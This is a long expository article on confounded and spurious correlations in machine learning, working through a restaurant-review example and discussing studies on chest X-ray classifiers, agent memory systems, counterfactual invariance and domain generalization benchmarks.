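Whether the edit solves Simon's problem depends on how the suspected cause varies. Suppose we could make each reviewer easy-going or fussy by tossing a coin. If temperament is a common cause, it would still affect both the food and the review, so pizza would still go with praise. If temperament is instead an intermediate step, with pizza making reviewers easy-going and so more likely to give praise, the coin toss would break its link with pizza and the correlation would disappear. But if we let temperament vary as it normally does, both explanations predict the same result. The study describes the cause as "free to vary", which could mean either. If it varied naturally, the edit adds little to the partial correlation, and the causal order still comes from the graph.

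The evidence is weaker for causes that nobody recorded. For instance, well-tuned agents tend both to explore a room in a spiral and to succeed, but the records don't include how well tuned an agent is. The researchers had to use a proxy, a recorded variable that the hidden cause affects, and they acknowledge that this leaves some uncertainty. As with our questionnaire, a proxy may leave some correlation even if the hidden cause explains all of it, so the test would reject some pairs whose correlation is spurious.

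With little data, we are also likely to make the opposite mistake and wrongly conclude that the proxy explained the whole correlation. The shopping data came from only 81 recorded sessions. If each session counted once, a test would miss a remaining correlation of 0.22 about half the time. The 10,545 shopping pairs all come from those 81 sessions and overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 10,545 independent pairs would.

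The researchers then put records containing these correlations into the agents' memories and measured how often the agents relied on them. With the language model Qwen3.6-27B, a memory system called AriGraph raised accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 51.9% to 86.2%, but it raised reliance on spurious correlations whose cause was unrecorded from 7.3% to 77.4%.

This comparison exaggerates the danger of memory, because the misleading records were only in the memory and agents without one never saw them. The result still shows that agents often act on misleading records when they find them. With another model, Llama 4, all four memory systems relied most on correlations that came from an unrecorded cause in three of the four datasets. The researchers suggest this is because the memory contains nothing the system could use to filter them out.

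Their remedy, CAMEL, doesn't require identifying the hidden cause. A memory system typically represents each record as a list of numbers, and CAMEL subtracts from each list the average for the records written during the same step of a task. This removes anything that affects all of those records equally, whether or not anyone recorded it. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL also ranks records lower if they seem to match only because they come from a similar situation.

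With Llama 4 and AriGraph, this reduced how often the agents relied on correlations produced by an unrecorded cause in the household tasks, from 61.8% of cases to 42.5%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 71.6% to 83.2%.

If each person had written several restaurant reviews, we could use the same idea by comparing each person's pizza reviews with their own sushi reviews. This would remove the effect of differences in temperament without a questionnaire. It works only if the hidden cause stays constant for each person. If people order pizza when they are in a good mood and sushi when they are in a bad one, pizza would still be correlated with praise.

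## Working out what happens when the association weakens or reverses

Suppose temperament explains why pizza is associated with praise on our website. We have learned from its reviews to guess "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi. Now we want to use this rule on a second website, where the association between food and sentiment has strength α′ instead of 0.6.

We can start with the case where the second website also has equal numbers of pizza and sushi reviews, and of positive and negative ones. The rule is right about the pizza-positive and sushi-negative reviews, each of which makes up (1 + α′)/4 of the total, so:

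accuracy = (1 + α′)/2

| Strength on the second website (α′) | Accuracy of the old rule | Information in the subject | Average loss of an 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.32 | 66% | 0.08 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 1.32 bits |
| −0.6 | 20% | 0.28 bits | 1.92 bits |

The subject is as informative at a correlation of −0.6 as at 0.6. Our rule fails on the second website because we learned it where the correlation was positive. A rule learned on the second website would be the opposite of ours and would be right there 80% of the time.

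A complete reversal is easy to notice if we can check a few answers. Among 20 reviews from the second website, we would expect about 4 correct guesses instead of 16. But we would need to check about 70 reviews to have a good chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 80% to 66%.

The last column of the table is for a forecaster who keeps giving pizza reviews an 80% chance of being positive and sushi reviews a 20% chance. *Log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. This forecaster loses 0.32 bits when the favoured outcome occurs and 2.32 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 1.32 − α′ bits. A forecaster who always says 50% loses 1 bit each time.

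Once α′ falls below about 0.32, we would do better to ignore the subject and forecast 50%. The forecasts can do harm even if the association has only weakened. At 0.32 the favoured outcome still occurs about two-thirds of the time, but the forecaster is too confident about it. If we score the forecasts by squared error instead, the threshold is 0.3.

### Adding a genuine feature

Usually we have other features to go on. Suppose the reviews are handwritten and we misread a favourable adjective as unfavourable, or the reverse, in a quarter of them. We make this mistake equally often for both foods and on both websites. The adjective as we read it is then a *genuine feature*, V, meaning we assume its relation to the label holds in every setting we consider. It is right 75% of the time. Among positive reviews, and among negative ones, its errors are independent of the subject.

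On the first website, our 1,600 reviews divide like this:

| | Adjective points the right way | Adjective points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject points the right way** | 960 | 320 |
| **Subject points the wrong way** | 240 | 80 |

The two features disagree in 560 reviews, and the subject is right in 320 of them, so we make the fewest errors by following the subject whenever they disagree. When they agree, the choice makes no difference, so we can follow the subject every time. This gets 1,280 reviews right, compared with 1,200 if we used only the adjective. Ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data, would favour the same rule.

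The rule can lose this gain of 5 percentage points on the second website, where the adjective is still right 75% of the time but the rule is right (1 + α′)/2 of the time. The rule does worse than the adjective alone when α′ is below 0.5. When α′ is −0.6, the rule gets 320 reviews right and the adjective gets 1,200.

If the association on the first website had been 0.4, the subject would have given the correct prediction only 70% of the time. The best rule would then have used the adjective, and its accuracy would not have depended on α′. With only two features, the rule is vulnerable to a change in the association when the confounded feature is the better predictor in training. With several genuine features, even a weak confounded feature can matter, because it may determine the prediction when the others are evenly split.

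Forecasters who give probabilities are a little safer. On the first website, a pizza review with an apparently unfavourable adjective has a 57% chance of being positive (odds of 4 to 3), so the best forecast there is close to even. A forecaster who combines both features in this way has a lower log loss than one who uses only the adjective, as long as α′ stays above about 0.33.

### Which changes weaken the association and which reverse it

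In the version with two types of reviewer, α is the product of the link between temperament and food (a = 0.8) and the link between temperament and sentiment (b = 0.75). A *confounding shift* can change either link or how common each type of reviewer is.

Suppose only the mix of reviewers changes. Temperament U is +1 for easy-going people and −1 for fussy ones, and we can call its average m. If half of the reviewers are of each type, m is 0. If 90% are easy-going, m is 0.8. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they vary together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

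covariance = ab − (am)(bm) = ab(1 − m²)

Since m² is never more than 1, the covariance can shrink to zero but can't change sign. With 90% easy-going reviewers, it falls from 0.6 to about 0.22. Of 1,600 reviews, 1,312 are now about pizza, and 87% of those are positive, compared with half of the 288 about sushi.

We would not see this change from accuracy alone. The old rule still gets 1,280 of these reviews right, or 80%, because how often X and Y agree depends only on a and b. But always guessing "positive" would do just as well, since 1,280 of the reviews are positive. If every reviewer were easy-going, the rule would still be right 80% of the time, but always guessing "positive" would be right 87.5% of the time.

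Changing a link has a more direct effect. If easy-going and fussy people differed less in how often they praise their food, so that b fell to 0.4, α′ would be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the 80% forecast stops being useful at about that value. If a celebrated pizzeria opened and fussy people took to pizza while easy-going people switched to sushi, a would become −0.8 and α′ would be −0.6. Reversing both links would bring α′ back to 0.6.

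With only two types of people, changing how many there are of each can't reverse the association between eating pizza and being generous, because it doesn't change which type eats more pizza or which is more generous. With more types, the direction of the association can depend on which types are common. The common cause in Eisenstein's grammar is a choice between four pairs of food and sentiment. At α = 0.6, pizza-positive and sushi-negative have probability 0.4 each, and the other two pairs have 0.1 each. Swapping these probabilities changes α to −0.6, although each pair still produces the same food and sentiment.

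Real common causes, such as which hospital a patient went to or where a reviewer lives, often have many values. An association may therefore not keep its direction, even if every link stays the same.

### Why frequencies should change more often than meanings

Eisenstein writes that correlations like the one between pizza and praise are unlikely to last, because we can easily imagine a setting where α has the opposite sign. But we can also imagine a barometer with its dial printed backwards, so we need some reason to think such changes are common before we expect them in practice.

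One reason comes from a hypothesis called *sparse mechanism shift*. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), we should think of a system as a set of separate mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes. When conditions change slightly, usually only some of these mechanisms change. For our reviews, the mechanisms are:

P(temperament) × P(food | temperament) × P(wording | temperament) × P(sentiment | wording)

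We calculate the probability of a positive sentiment given the food from all four factors, so a change in any one can alter it. The relation between wording and sentiment is itself one of the factors, so it changes only if that factor does. Suppose each factor has a 10% chance of being different on a new website, independently of the others. The relation between wording and sentiment then has a 10% chance of changing, while the association between food and sentiment has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴).

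*Towards Causal Representation Learning* gives the example of altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have stations at different heights, but a given altitude has much the same effect on temperature in both. A model fitted in Austria to predict temperature from altitude should therefore work in Switzerland. A model that predicts altitude from temperature may not, because its predictions also depend on how many stations each country has at each height. Predicting a cause from its effect can fail in this way even when the feature has nothing to do with confounding. For example, a fever is weaker evidence of flu in a month when hardly anyone has flu, although flu causes fever just as often.

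The hypothesis goes back to Herbert Simon, who proposed that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. It is still a hypothesis about what usually happens, and researchers have to assume it. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026), for instance, assumes that mechanisms change independently of each other and that each one changes in fewer than half of comparisons between settings.

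That paper uses the assumption to look for hidden causes. Suppose we compare pairs of websites and find that the share of pizza reviews differs in 20% of pairs, and the share of positive reviews also differs in 20%. If the reasons were unrelated, we would expect both to differ in only about 4% of pairs. If both differ in 15%, we should suspect that something we haven't recorded is changing them together. A change in the mix of reviewers would do this. When 90% of reviewers are easy-going instead of 50%, the share of pizza reviews rises from 50% to 82% and the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 80%.

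Eisenstein also argues, citing the linguist Douglas Biber, that how often people use a word varies between settings, while basic facts about words, such as whether "delicious" is praise, are generally stable. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad study *registers*, varieties of language used in particular situations, such as conversation or academic writing. They identify a register partly by features that might occur in any variety but are much more common in that one.

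The differences can be large. English speakers can say either "I thought that you did it" or "I thought you did it" with no change in meaning. Biber (2012), in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, compared 1,000 such clauses from each of three registers. People kept "that" in 14% of the clauses in conversation, 73% in newspapers and 94% in academic prose.

People also combine words differently in different registers. "Have" often goes with "dinner" or "fun" in conversation, but with "an effect on" in informational writing. This is closer to our problem because α also measures which words people use together. Biber argues that an average over a mixed collection of texts does not accurately describe any register. Likewise, if we pooled equal numbers of reviews from two websites with strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, we would learn a strength of 0.6, which is wrong for both.

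These figures show that frequencies vary a great deal, which supports half of Eisenstein's comparison, but they don't measure how often meanings change. Some words do change meaning, such as "sick", which is an insult to a chef and a compliment to a skateboarder. For most words, though, it is hard to think of a change in meaning as large as the difference between 14% and 94%.

### Confounded associations that last

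An association that comes entirely from a common cause can still be reliable. Air pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the weather, and a sailor can use the barometer to predict storms for a lifetime because the physics behind both links is the same in every port. The needle can break, and on a mountain it reads low in any weather, but a sailor can learn to recognise these exceptions.

Sparse mechanism shift is compatible with this. We gave every factor the same 10% chance of changing, which is reasonable only if we know nothing about them. If the three factors behind the barometer's association (how often the pressure falls, and its two links) each had a 1% chance of changing, the association would be unchanged in 97% of new settings, compared with the 90% we assumed for the relation between wording and sentiment.

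Some direct effects are less stable than this. Feder and colleagues give the example of the word "boring", which may count more against a book than against a kitchen appliance. To judge how long an association will last, we should ask what each link consists of. Physical links tend to last longer than links that depend on people's tastes or a hospital's procedures.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

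A hospital's procedures can create a strong association between how an image looks and whether the patient is ill. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition programs on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested the programs on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its pneumonia label also covered cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

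Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program that was trained on images from both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the 0.931 AUC came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each system, where that information can't help, the same program scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

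A separate program correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source. The hospital is the common cause because it influences both the marks on the image and the chance that the patient has pneumonia, but moving the token would not change whether the patient has it.

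Zech and colleagues also varied the strength of the association directly. They drew 10,000 patients from each system and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, but changed how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
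| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger gap between the hospitals made the programs better on the same two systems and worse in Indiana. All the Indiana patients came from one system, so the association disappeared there rather than reversing. The programs might still have matched the balanced program's 0.732 if they had learned as much about lungs. Perhaps they learned less because the hospital was a better guide, as the subject was in our handwritten reviews. They may also have been affected by irrelevant differences between the Indiana images.

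The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps with the interval for the balanced program. The original fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is also less alarming because programs trained on the NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so the program trained on both may have been the best of the three there. The difference between the hospitals had mainly inflated its score on images from the hospitals it was trained on.

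Image-recognition programs still often perform poorly on X-rays from collections they weren't trained on. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of program on each of four public collections and tested them on the others. After training on a Spanish collection, one type scored 0.944 on new images from that collection and 0.646 on images from a Stanford collection. Another program identified almost perfectly which collection an image came from.

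But this can't be quite the same mistake as in 2018. Rafferty and Rajan trained each diagnostic program on a single collection, so recognising the collection couldn't have helped it predict the diagnosis, though cues within a hospital could have. At Mount Sinai, for example, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a program could tell their images apart every time. The pneumonia rate was 33% in the emergency department and 41% on the wards. The four collections also differ in their patients and in how reliable their labels are. And scores didn't always fall. One type of program trained on the Stanford collection scored 0.816 on Stanford images and 0.880 on Spanish ones.

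### Reversing an association on purpose

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues studied a reversal in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). They used records from American intensive care units to predict which patients would die in hospital, training on three regions of the country and testing on the South.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this without changing the data. The program scored an AUC of 0.879 in the South, where a program trained on Southern data scored 0.852. Any confounded associations the first program had learned apparently did no harm there. This is some evidence for the barometer objection. As they point out, a program meant only for large American hospitals could do well while relying on spurious correlations that are consistent across the country.

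So they had to create a reversal themselves. They added a yes-or-no feature that matched the true outcome for only 10% of patients in the South, and made it match more often in the training regions. We can write its strength as the share of patients for whom it matches minus the share for whom it doesn't:

| Average strength in training | Strength in the South | AUC in the South |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.305 |
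| 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.694 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.865 |
| Feature not added | | 0.879 |

When the association was strongest, the program usually assigned a higher risk to patients who survived than to patients who died. The feature did almost no harm when there was no average association in training, because it was then of little use for prediction.

This experiment shows what ordinary training does with a feature whose association later reverses, but it doesn't measure how often confounded associations reverse. The researchers also built the feature from the outcome, so the two are correlated because the outcome causes the feature, as an illness causes a fever, and not because they share a common cause.

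They ran a more realistic version using the patients' gender. By discarding some records, they made deaths far more common among men than women in the training regions (80% against 5% in one of them) and less common among men in the South (10% against 50%). In the South, the program scored 0.652 with gender and 0.766 without it. They call this confounding, but we would call it selection, because they discarded records according to both gender and outcome, as our pizza-loving editor did. The program has the same problem either way, since it learns only from the records that remain.

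Results on tabular data also give the barometer objection some support. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks in which standard methods consistently match or beat methods designed to cope with changed conditions. If associations in such data often reversed, we might expect the standard methods to do worse. But the paper notes that the features in these tables are mostly causes of the label, in which case there may have been few spurious correlations to reverse. The methods designed for changed conditions may also not work very well.

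### Spanish code and English prose

In our handwritten reviews, ordinary training led the model to rely on the subject because it was more accurate than the adjective. We can't work out the result this way when two features are equally accurate. Researchers recently tested such cases with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They trained it to separate Spanish passages containing computer code from English passages of ordinary prose. The model could do this perfectly by recognising either the language or the code.

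The model then received Spanish prose and English code, which completely reversed the association between language and code. It sorted these passages by language, so it would not have worked as a code detector.

The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. They gave each feature a single strength, much like a chess player's rating, and predicted that the model would follow the stronger feature in each pair. This was correct for about 92% of pairs when they calculated the strengths without the pair they were predicting. Features that affect the whole text, such as its language, were among the strongest.

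The truth of the text was among the weakest cues. After learning to separate false first-person passages from true third-person ones, the model grouped a third-person passage with the true ones even though every sentence in it was false.

The direction of the association occasionally mattered too. The model learned to recognise mood when confident passages were cheerful and hedged ones gloomy, but it learned to recognise confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. Our calculations don't predict this, since changing the sign of α in training only reverses the rule for pizza and sushi. The researchers couldn't explain it either. They ran many experiments without reviewing the code in detail, and thought that at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong.

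The basic result is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on the exact strengths. It also shows why testing on more data of the same kind is not enough. A language detector and a code detector give identical outputs on Spanish code and English prose, however many passages we test.

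## Deciding whether to use the feature

We can't learn from more data of the same kind whether a confounded feature will fail, so we often have to decide whether to use it before we know. The decision depends first on what we want the feature for.

Suppose a restaurant serves both pizza and sushi, and as on our first website, 80% of its pizza reviews and 20% of its sushi reviews are positive. The owner takes sushi off the menu to get more positive reviews. If the same people keep coming and order pizza instead, half of all reviews will be positive, just as before. The plan would fail even if the correlation had held for decades.

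*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this mistake "causal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to control it. In the causal version, the measure changes as planned but the outcome people cared about doesn't, because the two were only correlated.

Removing the sushi might still improve the owner's reviews if it made fussy customers leave. If all of them went elsewhere, 87.5% of the reviews would be positive. No diner would enjoy a meal more than before, so the change would be a success if the owner wanted a better score, but not if the owner wanted happier customers.

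Knowing the subject can help someone who only wants to forecast the sentiment, unless they already know the common cause. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the hospital system an X-ray came from was enough to rank patients fairly well across the two systems. But a doctor at one of those hospitals already knows where the patient is, so that part of the program's performance doesn't help them.

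A forecast can also give people a reason to change the feature. Suppose our website promotes reviews that it expects to be positive, and restaurants respond by getting sushi eaters to mention pizza. In the handwritten reviews, predictions based on the subject were right 80% of the time, and those based on the adjective 75%. If the restaurants persuade one in six sushi reviewers, regardless of their opinion, the subject will predict no better than the adjective.

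Some reasons for ignoring a feature have nothing to do with accuracy. Veitch and colleagues note that if the feature is someone's sex or race, a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to it satisfies counterfactual fairness. An employer might have to meet this standard even if it makes the predictions worse.

### What we gain by discarding it

If we expect the association to change but don't know how, the obvious precaution is to ignore the feature. Veitch and colleagues prove two theorems about how well this works. They compare settings that share a causal graph and in which each label is equally common. The settings may differ in how often each value of the common cause occurs, or in which cases enter the data.

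Consider all the predictors that are counterfactually invariant to some attribute, such as the food, and pick the one with the lowest average loss in training. The first theorem is that this predictor also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the new setting, so we don't need data from there to find it. The loss can be squared error or log loss, and one of these conditions must hold:

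- The label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the text.
- The input causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection without confounding.
- The input causes the label, the association is purely spurious, it comes from confounding without selection, and the effects are additive.

An association is *purely spurious* if, once we know the attribute and the part of the input that it doesn't affect, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label. This condition could fail for "helpful" votes. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, and readers may find longer reviews more helpful. Length would then depend on sentiment and affect the votes.

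*Additive* means that the common cause raises or lowers the label by the same amount whatever the rest of the input is like:

Y = g(unaffected part of the input) + h(U) + noise

To see why this is necessary, suppose detail adds four votes to a book review but takes two away from a clothing review. If half the reviews are about books, detailed reviews get one extra vote on average. If only a fifth are about books, they get 0.8 fewer. Someone who learned from the first set of reviews that detail helps would be wrong about the second, even if they had ignored sentiment completely. If detail had the same effect on both kinds of review, the mix wouldn't change the average effect.

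We don't need additivity if the label causes the input. In the handwritten reviews, we read a positive reviewer's adjective as favourable 75% of the time on both websites. If half of the reviews on each website are positive, a review with a favourable adjective also has a 75% chance of being positive on either website.

The theorem's requirement that labels be equally common excludes the simplest confounding shift in our example, a change in the share of easy-going reviewers. In the last section, raising that share from 50% to 90% raised the share of positive reviews to 80%. Even an adjective that looks unfavourable then has a 57% chance of coming from a positive review, so always guessing "positive" beats following the adjective. The theorem does cover a change in the grammar's four-way choice, which can take α from 0.6 to −0.6 while half of the reviews stay positive.

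The first theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. A forecaster who uses both the subject and the adjective will still do better as long as the association holds. The second theorem also requires that the association be purely spurious, whatever the causal direction, and that every value of the attribute occur with more than one label. Under these conditions, the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor, invariant or not, over all the settings we are considering.

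In our review example, one possible website has α′ = 0. The subject is useless there, so no forecast can beat the best one based on the adjective alone. That forecast does equally well on every website, so no other forecast can have a better worst case. This may not hold if the association is not purely spurious, because an invariant predictor would have to ignore a review's length even if length helped on every website.

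Veitch and colleagues also tested the idea on Amazon reviews. They trained a language model to predict whether readers had found a review helpful, using data arranged so that sentiment and helpfulness had an association of −0.4. When they tested it on data with an association of 0.6, it did worse than chance. Models penalised in training for relying on sentiment were more accurate when the association changed and somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. They created the shift themselves, by using different vote thresholds for favourable and unfavourable reviews, so this is evidence that the penalty works against a large reversal but not that such reversals are common.

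If reversals are rare, protecting against the worst case may hurt performance more than it helps. Ignoring the subject of the handwritten reviews lowers our performance by 5 percentage points on the first website, and it helps only where α′ is below 0.5.

### Sixteen tests on data about people

The most extensive evidence for keeping non-causal features comes from tables of data about people. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt trained predictors on some populations and tested them on others, using 16 yes-or-no questions such as whether someone has diabetes or is unemployed.

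They used existing research to sort the features. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, this group included education and past smoking. A larger group of "arguably causal" features also included some, such as obesity and diet, that affect diabetes but may also change because of it. They counted high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes.

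In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the training populations and the new ones. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less when the population changed than that of predictors that used only causal features. It fell more only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal predictor simply guessed the more common answer.

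This isn't quite the comparison we need, because the sets of causal features were often tiny. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt had 7,491 features and classed five as causal. In seven tasks, models using only causal features did little more than predict the majority answer. The features they left out included many probable causes or effects of the label, not just confounded ones. Adding effects of the label improved accuracy in new populations in all five tasks that had them.

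It is more useful here to compare the arguably causal features with the full set, since any purely confounded features are among those that the full set adds. The fall in accuracy was indistinguishable between the two sets in 15 of the 16 tasks. So the extra features did no visible harm, but some tasks had very few of them. For predicting who receives food stamps, for example, 25 of the 28 features were at least arguably causal.

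Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Hardly any predicted significantly better in new populations than the full set, and the few that did were all for predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. They all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The one feature worth discarding was therefore a cause of the outcome, since that skill clearly affects whether the student gets the answer right.

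They stress that their results don't contradict the theory, because such data probably don't meet its assumptions. They also suggest a simple reason why using everything might work. If each population is a reweighted version of the others, with no weight equal to zero, the rule that makes the fewest errors in one makes the fewest in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when one state has more old people, but not if they depend on the label too. For example, we can turn our first website into one with α′ = −0.6 by counting each pizza-positive and sushi-negative review a quarter as much and every other review four times as much, and this reverses the best rule.

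### Could hidden confounding explain the result?

*When Shift Happens* gives a different explanation. If an unrecorded common cause becomes more or less frequent, the relation between the recorded causes and the label can change. A non-causal feature may then help predict the label because it carries information about the unrecorded cause.

In our review example, suppose we learned from the first website that half of the reviews are positive. On the next website, 90% of the reviewers are easy-going, so 80% of the reviews are positive. Someone who ignores the subject will still forecast a 50% chance that a review is positive. Someone who forecasts 80% for pizza and 20% for sushi will see many more pizza reviews, so their average forecast will rise to 69%. Using the subject corrects for much of the change, even though they don't know that the reviewers have changed.

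To test the explanation, the researchers compared five training methods on eight of the datasets, using the same groups of features as Nastl and Hardt. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and a neural network used ordinary training. Group DRO, IRM and VREx are designed to cope with changed conditions. The average accuracies in new populations were:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
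|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For every method except IRM, most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest made three of the five methods slightly worse. This is weak support for using features that don't affect the label.

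The figures may also depend heavily on how the researchers set up each method. In 2026, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues presented the same accuracies in conference slides for *When Shifts Happen*. But in a separate comparison of methods, the slides list the neural network's accuracy in new populations as 80.9%, compared with 73.3% in the earlier version of the paper. That difference is much larger than any effect of adding the last group of features.

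The direct evidence for hidden confounding is limited too. The researchers estimated how much the features, the label and the relations between them varied across populations, and found that all of these varied in all eight datasets. Hidden confounding would produce this, but so would different rules. If two states have different income limits for food stamps, the same household may qualify in only one of them. One set of estimates also can't be right as it stands, because it says that in seven datasets, knowing the population gave about 2 units of information about the label beyond what the features gave, and a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit.

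The theoretical argument is that, under hidden confounding, we should learn a separate relation for each environment. It relies on this equation:

information in the prediction = information in the features within each environment − information the prediction fails to use

This can't be exactly right in general. Suppose we combine equal numbers of reviews from a website with α = 0.6 and one with α = −0.6. Within each website, the subject carries 0.28 bits of information about the sentiment. But half of the pizza reviews in the combined set are positive, so the subject alone carries no information there, although the equation still gives 0.28 bits. The result assumes that the subject has some effect on the sentiment, or the sentiment on the subject, but a very slight effect would hardly change these numbers.

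The advice is still sensible in this example. If we know which website each review came from, we can use opposite rules on the two websites and be right 80% of the time on both. Without that information, the subject is useless for prediction.

### Did the features shift at all?

A simpler explanation is that the non-causal features in these datasets were stable. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the predictors: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had measured how much each feature's relation to the label changed between populations. Many of the largest changes were in features they had classed as causal, such as birthplace and race for income. For many of the other features, the relation hardly changed.

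Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or missed some confounders. Alternatively, the features may affect the label, but by different amounts in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California.

To show what would happen if the non-causal features did change, Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation in which a number y depends on a causal feature x, some non-causal features r and random noise:

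y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Training used s = 1. Using all the features worked better than using only x when s was still 1 in the test, but using only x worked better when s was −1.

In a simple version with one feature r, b is 1 and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. If we use only x, the average squared error is 1 + s², which is 2 in both tests. If we use both x and r, it is 1 + (1 − s)², which is 1 when s is 1 and 5 when s is −1. The two errors are equal at s = 0.5, so in this version using r increases the error once r has lost more than half of its original effect.

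The simulation doesn't show that non-causal features are more likely to change, since the researchers chose which part of the formula to reverse. If they had reversed the effect of x, the causal feature would have been the one to discard. Their evidence about real data also comes from only three of the 16 tasks, but it supports the view that the full set of features did better because those populations were not a hard test for it.

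According to Zuo and Wang's *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts don't disrupt the spurious correlations it uses. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found in their intensive care records that methods designed for changed conditions had a significant advantage only when the association the researchers had added was extreme.

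Results on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, show how much a method's performance can depend on which settings researchers include. Colour is associated with the label in one direction in the +90% and +80% settings and in the opposite direction in the −90% setting. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well in the first two settings and badly in the reversed one. Adding a +70% setting made little difference to this gap. Adding a −80% setting brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, presumably because the predictors could learn from another reversed setting.

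We can't decide whether to use a confounded feature by counting benchmark wins, because the counts depend on how often the benchmark builders included a reversed correlation. We need to know how likely a reversal is where we will use the predictor.

### A feature that stands in for a missing cause

Zuo and Wang have an example in which we can calculate exactly when a non-causal feature helps. The label is the sum of two causes and some noise, and we can observe only the second cause, C₂:

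Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The causes and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X has no effect on Y. By itself, X carries no information about Y, because C₁ pushes X and Y in the same direction, C₂ pushes them in opposite directions, and these influences cancel. But if we know C₂, we can add it to X and get C₁ plus noise, so X becomes a proxy for the missing cause.

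If we use only C₂, our best prediction is C₂ itself. The squared error is 2, of which 1 comes from C₁ and 1 from the noise in Y. If we also use X, our best estimate of C₁ is half of (C₂ + X), because half of the variance of that sum comes from C₁ and half from noise. The prediction becomes:

C₂ + ½(C₂ + X) = 1.5 C₂ + 0.5 X

We now miss half of C₁ and add half of the noise in X. The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, so the proxy removes a quarter of the original error.

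Suppose X later becomes noisier, perhaps because someone measures it less carefully, and we keep the same prediction formula. Extra noise with variance w adds w/4 to the error, so the error becomes 1.5 + w/4. If w is greater than 2, the error is more than 2, and we would do better without X.

The harm comes from keeping the old formula. If we could refit the formula in the new setting, we would give X less weight, and X would still help a little. With w = 2, the best weight is 0.25 and the error is 1.75.

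We can get some of this protection in advance by giving X less weight. With a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the error before any shift is 1.625, so we keep three-quarters of the benefit. X then becomes harmful only if w is greater than 6. This is often better than discarding the feature.

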